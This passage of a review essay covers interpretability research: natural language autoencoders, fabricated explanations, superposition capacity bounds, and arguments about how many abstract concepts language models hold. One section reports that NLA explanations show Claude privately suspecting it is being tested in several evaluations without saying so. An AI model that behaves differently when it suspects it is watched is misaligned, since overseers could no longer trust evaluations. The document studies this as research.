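Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove both the list and the question. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) contains two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation *h* into a few short paragraphs of text, *z*. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes this error as small as possible:

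‖*h* − reconstructor(*z*)‖²

The NLAs for three Claude models explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations, far more than the oracle lens. But an NLA can use up to about 500 tokens, and its reconstructor can learn to decode the verbalizer's text even if the words don't have their ordinary meaning. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations and translated them into French. This made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

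The researchers also edited explanations to see whether their content mattered. At the end of a line of verse, the NLA indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit in the explanation with a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. About half the time, Claude rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead.

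In another experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made Claude more likely to give an odd number. The edit didn't include a particular number, so the steering can't have worked by promoting certain words. But Claude's original behaviour in this test was fragile and apparently doesn't occur through Anthropic's public interface.

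The most thorough study looked for a rich concept, Claude's suspicion that it is being tested. The researchers sampled 50 positions from each of Claude's responses and had a language model check the explanations for those positions for signs of this suspicion. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses showed such signs, and in 7 of those 10 Claude never voiced the suspicion. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations showed such signs, both about designing evaluations.

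Steering Claude towards awareness of being tested made such explanations more common, and steering it away made them less common. Making the prompts look more realistic also tended to reduce them. These results are good evidence that Claude represents the suspicion that it is being tested, even when it doesn't express it. They don't show whether Claude has one concept of a test or combines several concepts, such as artificiality, examiners and scores.

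### How much do text readers make up?

NLA explanations contain many false statements about the text the model has read. One explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention. General statements about a text's theme were more accurate than specific ones, and statements that recurred at several positions were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for repeated themes and check them with other methods.

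However, we can only check an explanation's statements about the text. If it claims that the model is suspicious, we have nothing to compare that claim with. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that good reconstruction doesn't settle the matter either, because a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what it represents.

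For example, a verbalizer might mention a certain king whenever it receives an activation from a text about Korean court politics. The reconstructor would learn to rebuild that kind of activation from the king's name, and both would score well even if none of the texts mentioned him. Deleting true statements from real explanations harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so accuracy does affect the score somewhat, but the effect was too noisy to show whether a single statement was true.

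*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar method by Chalnev as early evidence of this problem. The method's explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

Two later studies try to reduce the errors. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) train the verbalizer to describe the whole range of activations that would fit its text, instead of a single one. This limited the growth of invented claims in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models. In the Claude models, the rate of false claims had stayed roughly flat during training, so the problem may depend on the model or on how researchers measure it. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing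 (2026) extended the method to reduce false claims and let an NLA use several layers and positions. They also found that training an NLA for too long can make it worse at some tests of whether it reveals hidden knowledge.

Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the oracle lens invents less because its reconstructor stays fixed while the oracle learns, but they haven't measured this.

### Have these methods found new meta-concepts?

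The oracle lens's comments at separators are the closest thing to new meta-tokens that researchers have found without choosing a concept in advance. They come from a handful of example prompts, and most describe the situation, such as a bug or a threat, rather than an operation the model is performing.

NLAs have also found ideas that nobody was looking for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the NLA explanations repeatedly included the idea that the user's real first language was Russian, even before the text mentioned vodka. Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They later found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

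That discovery supports the NLA's account, but only part of the account goes beyond a single token. In five such conversations, the researchers counted mentions of the language, such as "Russian" or "Arabic". The richer idea that the user is secretly a native speaker fits the training data well, but the verbalizer could have added it to a simpler representation of "Russian".

An NLA's training also encourages descriptions of processing. Before the main training, the researchers had Claude summarise texts by imagining what a language model "must be thinking about", and taught the verbalizer to imitate the summaries. The instructions suggested features such as an unclosed bracket or a hedging tone. If an explanation mentions that a bracket needs closing, the verbalizer may have found this in the activation, or it may have inferred it from other information there because it learned to include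 such remarks. The search for meta-tokens was meant to find algorithms, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that NLAs can't currently show which algorithms a model uses.

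## How many concepts could a model hold?

None of the methods for reading activations gives a reliable count of a model's concepts, but we can work out how large that count could be. A model the size of Qwen3.6-27B has room for far more concepts than it has dimensions (5,120), and nothing in the geometry rules out millions. The tighter limits are how many concepts are active at once and how many the weights can compute.

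### How many nearly perpendicular directions fit?

Suppose each concept has its own direction, as in the linear representation hypothesis that Park and colleagues formalised. Two directions are perpendicular if the cosine of the angle between them is 0. Only 5,120 directions can all be exactly perpendicular in Qwen, but many more fit if the cosine for each pair can be anywhere between −*c* and *c*. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses a standard proof of this.

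We build each vector by tossing a coin *d* times, writing 1/√*d* for heads and −1/√*d* for tails. Every vector then has length 1, and the cosine between two of them is the average of *d* random numbers, each either 1 or −1. For large *d*, this average is usually close to zero. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that it strays beyond *c*:

P(|cosine| > *c*) ≤ 2 exp(−*dc*²/2)

Since *n* vectors form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, the probability that at least one pair is too close is less than:

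*n*² exp(−*dc*²/2)

This is at most 1 if *n* is no larger than exp(*dc*²/4). Some sequence of coin tosses must then produce *n* vectors that are all nearly perpendicular. For *d* = 5,120, the proof guarantees these numbers:

| Largest cosine allowed | Smallest angle | Vectors guaranteed to fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 87.1° | 24 |
| 0.1 | 84.3° | about 360,000 |
| 0.2 | 78.5° | about 10²² |

These are lower bounds on what fits. At 0.05, the proof guarantees only 24 vectors, although we know that 5,120 exactly perpendicular ones fit.

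Choosing the directions carefully instead of at random would hardly reduce their average overlap, however. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a result that sets a minimum for the total squared overlap between *n* directions. If Qwen had one direction for each of its 248,320 tokens, the typical cosine (the root mean square) would have to be at least 0.0138. For coin-toss vectors it is only slightly higher, at 0.0140.

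### What happens when many concepts are active at once?

Storing a concept is useful only if later layers can detect whether it is active. Suppose a vector is the sum of *k* concept directions, each with strength 1. A later layer can check for a concept by taking the dot product of the vector and that concept's direction. If the concept is absent, the result should be zero, but it is instead a sum of *k* small cosines, called interference.

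With random directions, the positive and negative cosines partly cancel, leaving interference of about √(*k*/*d*). *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* finds roughly 25 J-lens vectors active at once, and for *k* = 25 the interference is 0.07. A threshold of 0.5 would then separate present concepts from absent ones. Even with a million stored concepts, we would expect fewer than one false detection per 100,000 vectors.

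The number of active concepts matters much more than the number stored. If 300 concepts are active, which is about the upper limit Anthropic reported for the average number of active latents in its Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, interference rises to 0.24 and about 2% of absent concepts exceed the threshold. With a million stored concepts, that would mean about 19,000 false detections alongside 300 real ones.

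These estimates assume that all active concepts are equally strong and that their directions are unrelated. A concept with a strength of 0.1 would barely stand out from interference of 0.07. Concepts that often appear together, such as "beach" and "sand", may also have similar directions, so their contributions would add up instead of cancelling.

In the worst case, all the cosines have the same sign and the interference approaches *kc*. To keep this below 0.5 with 25 active concepts, every cosine would have to stay under 0.02. The coin-toss proof guarantees this for 248,320 directions only with about 124,000 dimensions, 24 times as many as Qwen has. Fewer may be enough for Qwen, because it doesn't have to handle every possible combination of concepts equally well.

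### Why are rare concepts cheap to store?

Interference between concepts does little harm if they are seldom active together. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained very small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions than there were features, then reconstruct them. When each feature was active rarely enough, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions.

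Shi and colleagues work through the simplest case, with two features and one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. If the network stores the first feature and always outputs 0 for the second, its expected squared error is *p*.

Alternatively, it can store the first feature minus the second. A positive number then means the first is active, and a negative number means the second is. This fails only when both are active and cancel out, which happens with probability *p*². The network then gets both features wrong, so the expected error is 2*p*². If each feature is active 1% of the time, sharing the dimension reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. If each is active more than half the time, sharing increases the error.

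The reconstruction depends on ReLU setting negative values to zero. Without it, the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, no matter how rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore score poorly on a feature that the network recovers well.

Sharing can also destroy information. Three features fit in a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one of them is active, the readings for the other two are negative, and ReLU sets them to zero. But when all three are equally active, their directions add up to zero, so no method of reading the vector could distinguish this case from one where none is active.

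Whether a toy network stores a feature depends on how rare and important the feature is. Some features get their own dimension, some share one, and the network drops the rest. A small change in rarity or importance can abruptly switch a feature from one outcome to another.

We can also measure what share of a dimension each feature uses. A feature perpendicular to all others uses a whole dimension, while each feature in an opposite pair uses half. The shares can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, so if Qwen had a million features, the average share would be at most 0.005. This shows how crowded the space is, but a feature with a tiny share can still be readable if few others are active.

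Since richer concepts tend to be rarer, they could be cheap to store, but their rarity also gives training fewer occasions to learn them.

### How many features can the next layer read?

Garg and colleagues studied how many dimensions a layer needs if a fixed set of linear readouts must recover every feature to within a small error. The readouts had to work for every combination of up to *k* active features out of *n*. They proved that a number of dimensions proportional to *k*² log *n* is enough, and that the minimum isn't much lower.

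The number of features that a layer can both store and read linearly therefore still grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. Going from a million features to a trillion doubles log *n*, so it roughly doubles the number of dimensions required. Doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the number of dimensions required.

More elaborate readouts need fewer dimensions. In compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering data from few measurements, an algorithm searches for the simplest combination of features that reproduces the vector, and it needs only about *k* log(*n*/*k*) dimensions. For 25 active features out of a million, that is about 265 dimensions, compared with 8,600 under the *k*² log *n* formula for linear readouts. Both figures leave out unknown constants, so we can't conclude that Qwen's 5,120 dimensions are too few for linear readouts. But they do show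 that a vector may contain much more than linear readouts can extract. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) makes a related distinction between linear superposition, in which a linear readout can recover a feature, and non-linear superposition, in which it can't.

Adding a threshold and a ReLU to each linear readout hardly lowers Garg and colleagues' requirement, which is that every combination must work. ReLU made a large difference in the toy networks, but those could fail on rare combinations as long as their average error was low.

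Garg and colleagues also show that features can be readable without having nearly perpendicular directions. If the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, a later layer can read "cat" along a different direction that is perpendicular to "happy". In principle, all the features could have almost parallel directions and still be readable. This requires long vectors, though, because if the vectors for storing and reading features all have lengths close to 1, the features' directions must be nearly perpendicular. A cluster of similar directions therefore doesn't prove that the concepts interfere with each other.

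A layer also takes only one linear reading per neuron. If it has 20,000 neurons, it takes only 20,000 readings, even if the previous layer has stored more features that could be read. Garg and colleagues suggest that each layer must therefore do more than extract individual features.

### Is it harder to compute concepts than to store them?

A model has to compute most concepts, such as New Zealand, before it can store them. Researchers have studied a simple version of this problem, logical AND, in which a new feature is active only if two existing features are both active.

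The obvious method uses one neuron per pair of features. For features *x* and *y* with values of 0 or 1, the neuron computes ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1), which is 1 only when both features are 1. With 1,000 features, this method needs 499,500 neurons.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that shares neurons between pairs of features. Each neuron is connected to a random selection of features and responds when at least two of them are active. To check for a particular pair, a readout averages all the neurons connected to both features. Other active features trigger some of these neurons too, but if few features are active, the average stays close to the right answer. The number of neurons needed grows only about as fast as √*n*, where *n* is the number of features, ignoring logarithmic factors.

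Errors would build up over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues added layers that correct them. They proved that a network of width *d* can then imitate a logic circuit with about *d*^1.5 features per layer. At Qwen's width, this would be about 366,000 features.

But that figure ignores the effect of having several features active at once. The required width also grows with the square of the number of active features, so allowing 25 reduces the formula's result from 366,000 to 23. A network could easily do better by giving each feature its own dimension. The formula describes how capacity grows in very large networks and is a poor estimate for a real one. Shi and colleagues make a similar criticism of another of these results, which includes the eighth power of a logarithm. For a million features, that factor alone is about 25 billion.

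Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, instead looked for a limit that no design could exceed. Suppose that we want an architecture to compute any ordered list of *n* ANDs, depending on how we set its weights. Every list needs different weights. Even with the *n* pairs fixed, there are *n*! possible orders, so the weights must contain at least this many bits:

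log₂(*n*!) ≈ *n* log₂ *n* − 1.44*n*

Adler and Shavit extended the argument to networks that make some mistakes. They concluded that if the number of layers and the bits per weight are fixed, the number of features a network can compute grows no faster than *w*²/log *w*, where *w* is its width. At a width of 5,120, this is about 2 million, ignoring constants. The number of features the network can store grows exponentially with its width.

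They also designed a network that comes close to this limit without errors. It works well when at most two features are active. For *k* active features, the resources it needs grow by a factor of at least *k*2^*k*, which is about 840 million for *k* = 25.

Researchers disagree about why Adler and Shavit's network has a higher capacity than Hänni and colleagues' network. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the difference to the thresholds that Adler and Shavit's network applies between stages, where Hänni and colleagues' network passes on approximate values. Shi and colleagues reply that this can't be the whole explanation, because the tasks also differ. Hänni and colleagues' network for pairs always computes every pair, while Adler and Shavit require an architecture that can compute any chosen list of pairs.

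### What could 27 billion parameters compute?

We can apply Adler and Shavit's formula to a model with 27 billion parameters. If each parameter supplies one usable bit, setting log₂(*n*!) equal to 27 billion gives about 950 million features across the whole model. If each parameter supplies 16 bits, the most that a 16-bit number can hold, the formula gives about 13 billion.

These figures depend on three assumptions:

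- **Every feature is an AND of two others.** Real concepts may depend on many inputs and vary in strength.
- **The features follow no pattern.** If one rule generates thousands of concepts, the weights only need to store the rule. In Hänni and colleagues' design, for example, random connections are enough to compute every pair.
- **The weights do nothing else.** In reality, they also have to store facts and grammar and select the next token.

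The number of concepts could therefore be higher than the formula gives if many of them follow rules, or lower if other tasks take up most of the weights. The formula also applies to an architecture that can learn any list of features, and a particular trained model may need far fewer bits. Adler and Shavit suggest extending their argument to language models by showing that different random shufflings of the training text produce sufficiently different models, but they have not proved this.

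Despite these problems, the estimate is useful to compare with the 10²² directions that could fit in Qwen. A model with 27 billion parameters couldn't learn 10²² unrelated concepts one by one, even though their directions would fit.

### Do trained networks learn to share neurons in this way?

Designing an efficient network doesn't show that training would find it. Shi and colleagues describe attempts to train networks with 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions. The first network seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. A second group found that the task accidentally mixed the inputs, and the network's advantage disappeared when they removed this mixing.

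A third group then trained a network on the corrected task. With the usual squared error, it computed only half of the 100 functions. When the researchers penalised large errors more heavily, the network's errors were spread much more evenly over all the functions. With a fourth-power penalty, it used 5 to 7 neurons for each function. Small networks can therefore learn to share neurons, but this depends on how researchers train them.

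*Compressed Computation* (2025) found another difference between designed and trained networks. A small network trained to compute the AND of every pair of inputs did not form a separate circuit for each pair, even when it had enough neurons to do so.

Networks can also make features readable without learning them. Hänni and colleagues proved that, in a wide enough network with random weights, linear readouts can recover the AND of every pair of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, that adds almost 500,000 readable features. These would count as concepts only if the model used them.

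### How many ideas can a model express by combining concepts?

A model doesn't need a separate direction for every idea it can express. Suppose it has only its 248,320 token directions and activates 25 of them at a time. The number of possible sets is:

248,320! / (25! × 248,295!) ≈ 10¹¹⁰

Even a stock of 1,000 concepts would give about 10⁵⁰ sets of 25.

The residual stream could easily distinguish this many sets in principle. Shi and colleagues point out that the number of distinguishable vectors depends on the precision of each coordinate. Even if each of Qwen's 5,120 coordinates had only two distinguishable values, there would be 2^5,120 possible vectors, or about 10^1,541.

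Most of the 10¹¹⁰ sets would be meaningless. Many others would be nearly identical, because tokens such as "cat" and "Cat" probably have similar directions. If only 50,000 of the directions were distinct, there would still be about 10⁹² sets.

If a model can express even a tiny fraction of these ideas, it must build most of them from parts, because 27 billion parameters can't hold a separate entry for each. But we can't infer from this how many parts it has, since either 10,000 or 10 million stored concepts would fit in Qwen and could be combined in more ways than anyone could list. An untrained copy of Qwen would have the same 5,120 dimensions and room for the same 10²² directions, despite having learned no concepts. Room for many concepts is therefore no reason to predict that a model has them.

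## What reasons are there to expect many abstract concepts, or few?

Neel Nanda expected language models to have many rich, abstract concepts before his group had found any meta-tokens. He doesn't regard the few they found as strong evidence for this, and writes that he "already thought this was likely on priors". He doesn't list his reasons there, but we can reconstruct them from his explanation of why the J-lens works. Other researchers have given further reasons to expect many abstract concepts, while sceptics doubt that much of a model's knowledge takes the form of concepts at all.

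Many of the arguments for expecting many concepts apply to concepts of any kind, including simple ones. For example, a model that reads numbers digit by digit may have a concept of twenty-two, which no single token names but which isn't a rich idea. An argument can therefore support the existence of many concepts beyond single tokens without giving much reason to expect many rich ideas like "the writer suspects that this is a test".

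### Why would a model need concepts that have no token?

Nanda starts with calculations that take several steps. To work out (3 + 4) × 2 without writing anything down, a model has to find 7 first, although 7 appears in neither the question nor the answer. Each layer takes its input from the residual stream, so a later layer can use the 7 only if an earlier one has put it there. A model that does several steps in one pass must therefore keep intermediate values in the residual stream, as a kind of working memory.

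A model could still store the 7 differently in every calculation, and then it would have no general concept of seven. Nanda thinks reuse makes this unlikely. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it seems to look up many facts about him immediately, including basketball and Chicago, before it is clear which will be relevant. Many later steps may need "basketball", and they should handle it the same way for any other player, so it is efficient for them all to use one direction for it.

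Suppose a model links 1,000 names to basketball, and 50 later operations use that concept. The model would need 50,000 codes if each pair of a name and an operation had its own, but with one shared direction it needs only 1,000 connections to write to the direction and 50 to read from it. Nanda grants that this saving disappears for a value that only one circuit produces and only one other circuit reads, so the model may have no shared direction for it.

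None of this depends on the model's vocabulary. In many models, each digit is a separate token, and Nanda thinks such a model probably has a direction for twenty-two if 22 comes up as an intermediate result.

The experiments that swapped "spider" for "ant" are good evidence for the working memory, but twenty-two is a less convincing example than it seems, because a model could represent it without giving it its own direction. The model could store 22 as a 2 in the tens place and a 2 in the units place, and would then need only 20 directions for all the numbers from 0 to 99. Or it could arrange numbers along a curve, much as some models arrange the days of the week. Later layers could still use the number in either case.

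The argument from reuse suggests that we should expect dedicated directions for rich concepts with many consequences. "This sentence is a joke" affects the tone and wording of a reply and whether to take a claim literally, so many parts of a model could use a shared direction for it. "A remark about the weather by a retired Danish dentist" takes longer to describe, but hardly anything later in the text depends on that exact combination. Concepts with many consequences may be a small share of all the rich concepts a model can handle.

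### Does predicting text require a model to find its hidden causes?

What people write depends on things that the text may never state, such as their mood, their purpose and whom they are writing for. A model that works these out should make better predictions. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, turned this idea into a theorem. They assume that a set of hidden concepts *c* produces both the text so far, *x*, and the next token, *y*:

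*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*y* | *c*) *p*(*c* | *x*)

The sum runs over every possible combination of concepts. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model that predicts perfectly has a last-layer vector *f*(*x*) close to:

*f*(*x*) ≈ *A* log *p*(*c* | *x*) + *b*

Here log *p*(*c* | *x*) is a list with one number for each combination of concepts, and *A* and *b* are the same for every text. If two texts differ in just one binary concept, such as whether they are in English or French, their vectors should differ along a direction specific to that concept. This would explain why steering and linear probes work as well as they do.

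The theorem requires ideal training and concepts with discrete values. The text and the next token together must also leave almost no doubt about the concepts. A model with Qwen's dimensions would need 5,121 tokens with sufficiently varied output directions, and the probabilities of the concepts must be nearly the same whichever of these tokens is given alone. Liu and colleagues consider this last condition reasonable because a single concept can produce many different tokens. It seems plausible for "the" and "of", but less so for "goalkeeper" and "photosynthesis", which suggest very different subjects.

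The requirement that text reveal its causes is especially hard for rich concepts to meet. Liu and colleagues point out that a speaker's intent or tone can shape a sentence without showing in it. The approximation is therefore likely to be poor for these concepts, although longer text gives more clues. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, hidden concepts became easier to recover as the number of observed variables grew.

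Even if all the conditions hold, a model may not keep every concept separate. With 27 yes-or-no concepts, the list has 2²⁷ entries (about 134 million), which *A* reduces to a few thousand numbers. The model need not lose anything if the concepts are independent, because 27 numbers can then summarise the whole list, but it may be impossible to recover every concept if they interact in complicated ways. The abstract of *I Predict Therefore I Am* in a conference listing calls the transformation "invertible", but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is.

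The researchers tested the theory on 27 contrasts between paired words, using models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families. For each contrast, they calculated the difference between the paired vectors and trained a linear classifier. Each classifier lined up much more with the difference for its own contrast than with the others. This agrees with the theory, but we would expect much of it anyway, because the classifiers and the differences came from the same pairs, and unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular.

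The theorem takes the set of hidden concepts as given, so we can't use it to count them. It is still one of the better reasons to expect rich concepts, because a writer's beliefs and intentions are among the causes of text. But a model only has to distinguish causes that lead to different text. If sarcastic and sincere praise always led to the same continuations, training wouldn't reward the model for telling them apart.

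### How many things are worth learning?

As language models grow, their average prediction error, called the loss, falls smoothly and predictably. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain this with a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either learns a quantum or doesn't, and it learns the most frequently used ones first. They assume that the *k*th quantum on the list is useful for a share of predictions proportional to:

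1 / *k*^(α + 1)

After a model has learned the first *n* quanta, the loss that further learning could remove is proportional to *n*^−α. If every quantum uses the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to the model's size, so we can estimate α from how the loss falls as models grow. For six Pythia models, α was about 0.083. A seventh, larger model didn't fit the trend.

An exponent this small implies an extremely long list. If each prediction depends on exactly one quantum, the formula gives the following shares:

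| Quanta learned | Predictions that need a quantum the model hasn't learned |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 54% |
| 1 million | 30% |
| 1 billion | 17% |

A model would then never run out of useful things to learn, and larger models would keep adding rarer ones.

Michaud and colleagues first tried the idea on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd, and some subtasks came up much more often than others. Small networks learned most subtasks suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while their average loss fell smoothly. The researchers had built the long tail of rare subtasks into the task, so the result shows only that the explanation can work.

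In real text, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues call those tokens polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on many genes, and suggest that several quanta contribute to each prediction. But we would see the same thing if models improved gradually and had no indivisible skills. The researchers also grouped tokens by how learning from each would change the model's weights, and tentatively found that the group sizes roughly followed the expected pattern.

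*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training. So the assumption that models learn the list in order, at a speed that depends on frequency, is probably too simple.

We also can't turn the theory into a count, because nobody knows how many parameters a quantum takes. A model with 27 billion parameters would have room for 27 million quanta at 1,000 parameters each, but only 27,000 at a million parameters each.

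A quantum isn't the same as a concept, either. Knowing that Michael Jordan played basketball could be one quantum, but a model can learn this fact by connecting two concepts it already has. A million more facts might therefore require few new concepts, so the long tail is better evidence that models know a lot than that they have many concepts.

The theory does help answer the objection that rich concepts may be too rare to learn. Michaud and colleagues assume that a model needs a certain number of examples of each quantum. If that number is 1,000 and the training text contains 10 trillion tokens (both figures are invented), a model could learn something that comes up once in 10 billion tokens. Suppose a simple idea comes up once in 10,000 tokens and each added detail makes it ten times rarer. The model could then still learn the idea with six details added. More passes over the same text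 wouldn't extend this limit, because repetition doesn't create new rare skills, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes.

### Why should concepts match the vocabulary?

Companies fix a model's vocabulary before training, usually by merging characters that often occur together. A piece of text therefore becomes a token because it is common, not because it expresses a useful idea. It would be a strange coincidence if Qwen had concepts for its processing only where the Chinese part of its vocabulary contained a suitable phrase, such as the one for "what does it mean".

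The number of concepts with single-token names is also smaller than the size of the vocabulary. "Dog", "dog" and the words for dog in other languages can each take up an entry, and many entries are just fragments of words.

However, a token may help a model to develop the concept it names. Nanda describes shared directions as a coordination problem: any direction will work as long as all parts of the model use the same one. If a concept often leads the model to write a particular token, the direction that makes this token more likely is an obvious candidate for representing the concept. Training could reinforce this direction a little in many contexts, while the effects of other, arbitrary directions would cancel out.

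A sceptic could conclude that concepts with their own tokens are more likely to get a shared direction, while others stay scattered across separate circuits. Perhaps Qwen uses a direction for "what does it mean" in English text only because training on Chinese text led it to develop one. Training two otherwise identical models, one with the Chinese phrase tokens and one without, would test this directly. Nanda suspects that both would have the concept.

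The pull towards tokens can't be overwhelming, because J-lens directions captured only a small share of a typical concept vector in Claude. This pull affects a concept's direction more than whether the model needs the concept. The direction for "New Zealand" can also lie partly along the directions for "New" and "Zealand" without being just their sum.

Human languages also differ in which ideas have their own word. German has a common word for the day after tomorrow, *übermorgen*, where modern English uses a phrase. Mandarin has different words for several relatives whom English speakers all call "aunt". English speakers can easily think about these ideas, so the lack of a word is weak evidence that an idea is missing or useless.

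People also follow regularities that most have never named. English speakers say "a big red car" rather than "a red big car", and a model has to learn the same preference to predict what they write. Models encounter situations that people have rarely had reason to name, such as continuing a conversation after a summary has replaced the earlier part.

The vocabulary argument makes it very likely that models have some concepts without tokens, but the concepts it gives as examples aren't especially rich. Many words that have no equivalent in another language can be translated with a phrase, and the order of adjectives is a minor rule of grammar. The plans that grandmasters studied in AlphaZero's games are better evidence that a network can have rich ideas without names, although AlphaZero didn't learn from human text.

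### Do different models arrive at the same concepts?

If models with different designs and training develop the same concept, the concept probably reflects something useful in the text rather than an accident of training. For example, GPT-2 and Mistral both arrange the weekdays in a circle, and four different models have attention heads that copy whole words. Michaud and colleagues expect this pattern because, in their theory, models learn things in the same order, so a larger model should learn what a smaller one has learned and then more.

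But two models could share a thousand concepts or ten million, so knowing that they share concepts doesn't help us estimate the total. Researchers also tend to look for the same familiar concepts in every model, such as weekdays, countries and antonyms, and finding those doesn't show that models share less familiar ones. And if two models were trained on much the same web pages, they could share the quirks of those pages as well as useful ideas.

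Comparing models of different sizes might be more informative, because it could show whether the number of concepts keeps growing with size. *What makes larger models better* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to compare four models of the same depth and different widths. The larger models stored more features, but they also performed better with a similar set of features. The comparison left out whatever the autoencoders failed to reconstruct, so we can't tell how much each effect contributed to the improvement.

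*Scaling Laws and Superposition* (2024), a short note, uses scaling laws to argue that two popular assumptions can't both be true: that different models share the same features, and that superposition fully explains how models store them. The note doesn't settle which to give up. Together with the four-model comparison, it is a reason not to treat every improvement in a model's predictions as a sign of additional concepts.

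### Could a model know something without having a concept of it?

Lewis Smith, who wrote about this question while working on interpretability at Google DeepMind, accepts that models represent many things as directions but doubts that everything a model knows takes this form. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation, in which a system behaves as if it knows a rule that isn't stated anywhere inside it.

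Picturing the board doesn't explain how a chess player chooses a legal move, because the player still has to choose a legal move on the pictured board. At some point the explanation has to end with the player just moving the knight correctly. A network could move knights correctly using a collection of narrow rules of thumb, without any direction representing "knights move in an L shape".

One argument that many features remain undiscovered is that Claude 3 Sonnet could name London boroughs that had no latents of their own. Smith replies that this follows only if a model needs a separate direction for everything it knows. The model might instead produce those names when asked, using circuits that don't represent each borough explicitly.

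A more radical view is that text contains only scattered information about the things it describes, and that a model trained on text learns this information in equally scattered pieces. Such a model might encode how people address a king, what happens at a coronation and who inherits the throne, without any single concept that connects these facts. Llama 3.1's apparent lack of a general concept of "next" fits this view.

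Those who expect shared concepts can reply that many facts about kings become relevant in the same situations, so detecting such a situation once is more efficient for a model than maintaining many incomplete detectors. For example, a latent for code errors in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to several kinds of mistake in different programming languages. A defender of the fragment view could say that this latent tracks how people write about errors, not the errors themselves. Even if that is true, the latent could still count as a concept in the sense used here, because a concept doesn't have to capture everything about its subject.

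Smith's most striking example of tacit knowledge is less relevant to language models. AlphaZero may choose a move because of a search that goes 200 moves deep, without any part of its network representing the reason. But that search runs the network many separate times. A language model has a fixed number of layers for each token, and Smith would be surprised to find such a literal search in its weights. The rules that a layer applies can remain tacit, but any result that a later layer uses has to be in the residual stream, even if it doesn't lie along a single direction.

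Qwen's method for finding lowest common multiples fits this distinction, since its answers depended on the value of the greatest common divisor (GCD) but not on the direction for the token "gcd". When the GCD is 9, for example, Qwen may represent the number 9 and divide by it without representing that its method involves a GCD.

If this is typical, models may have fewer concepts of their own processing than researchers hoped to find by searching for meta-tokens. A model needs to represent an operation mainly when it chooses it at one point and carries it out later, as it does when it infers from examples that it should give antonyms. Interpreting an odd sentence could be another case, because the model has to notice the oddity before it can work out the meaning.

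Smith also gives a reason to expect unfamiliar concepts. Many computer programs count how many times they have repeated a step, and this count may not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. He would find it somewhat surprising if language models had no intermediate values like this. We might not understand such a value until we knew which computation used it, so some of the latents that researchers can't label may be real parts of a computation. These would add to the number of unnamed concepts, though they may be as simple as a step counter.

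### When is a rich idea worth storing?

The simplest argument for few concepts is that a model can combine a modest number of them into more ideas than anyone could list. Smith compares an ever-growing catalogue of features to a numbering scheme in a Jorge Luis Borges story, in which a character gives every number its own name and can't see why counting with digits is better.

But a model can hold the parts of an idea without having drawn the conclusion. A white lie, for example, is a remark that is both false and kind. If a model only adds its directions for "false" and "kind", every later step that depends on white lies has to check for both. A purely linear reading can't do this reliably, because a very kind remark that is true could give the same total as a moderately kind one that is false. If 50 later steps need the answer, it takes less computation to work it out once and store the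 result along its own direction.

A combination also needs its own concept when its meaning goes beyond the meanings of its parts, as with Red Square, the plaza in Moscow. For most other combinations, a separate concept is worth storing only if the combination appears often enough for the model to learn it and many later steps use the result. These conditions rule out most of the ideas that a model could express.

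The arguments from the vocabulary and the long tail of useful knowledge support many concepts, but these could all be names, facts and small regularities. The arguments from reuse and hidden causes favour rich concepts in particular. They apply best to facts about a situation that affect much of the text that follows, such as that a speaker is joking, that the user's first language is Russian or that a conversation is a test. Nobody knows how many such facts are useful for predicting text, and a model with a few hundred directions for them would fit the theory about as well as one with a million.
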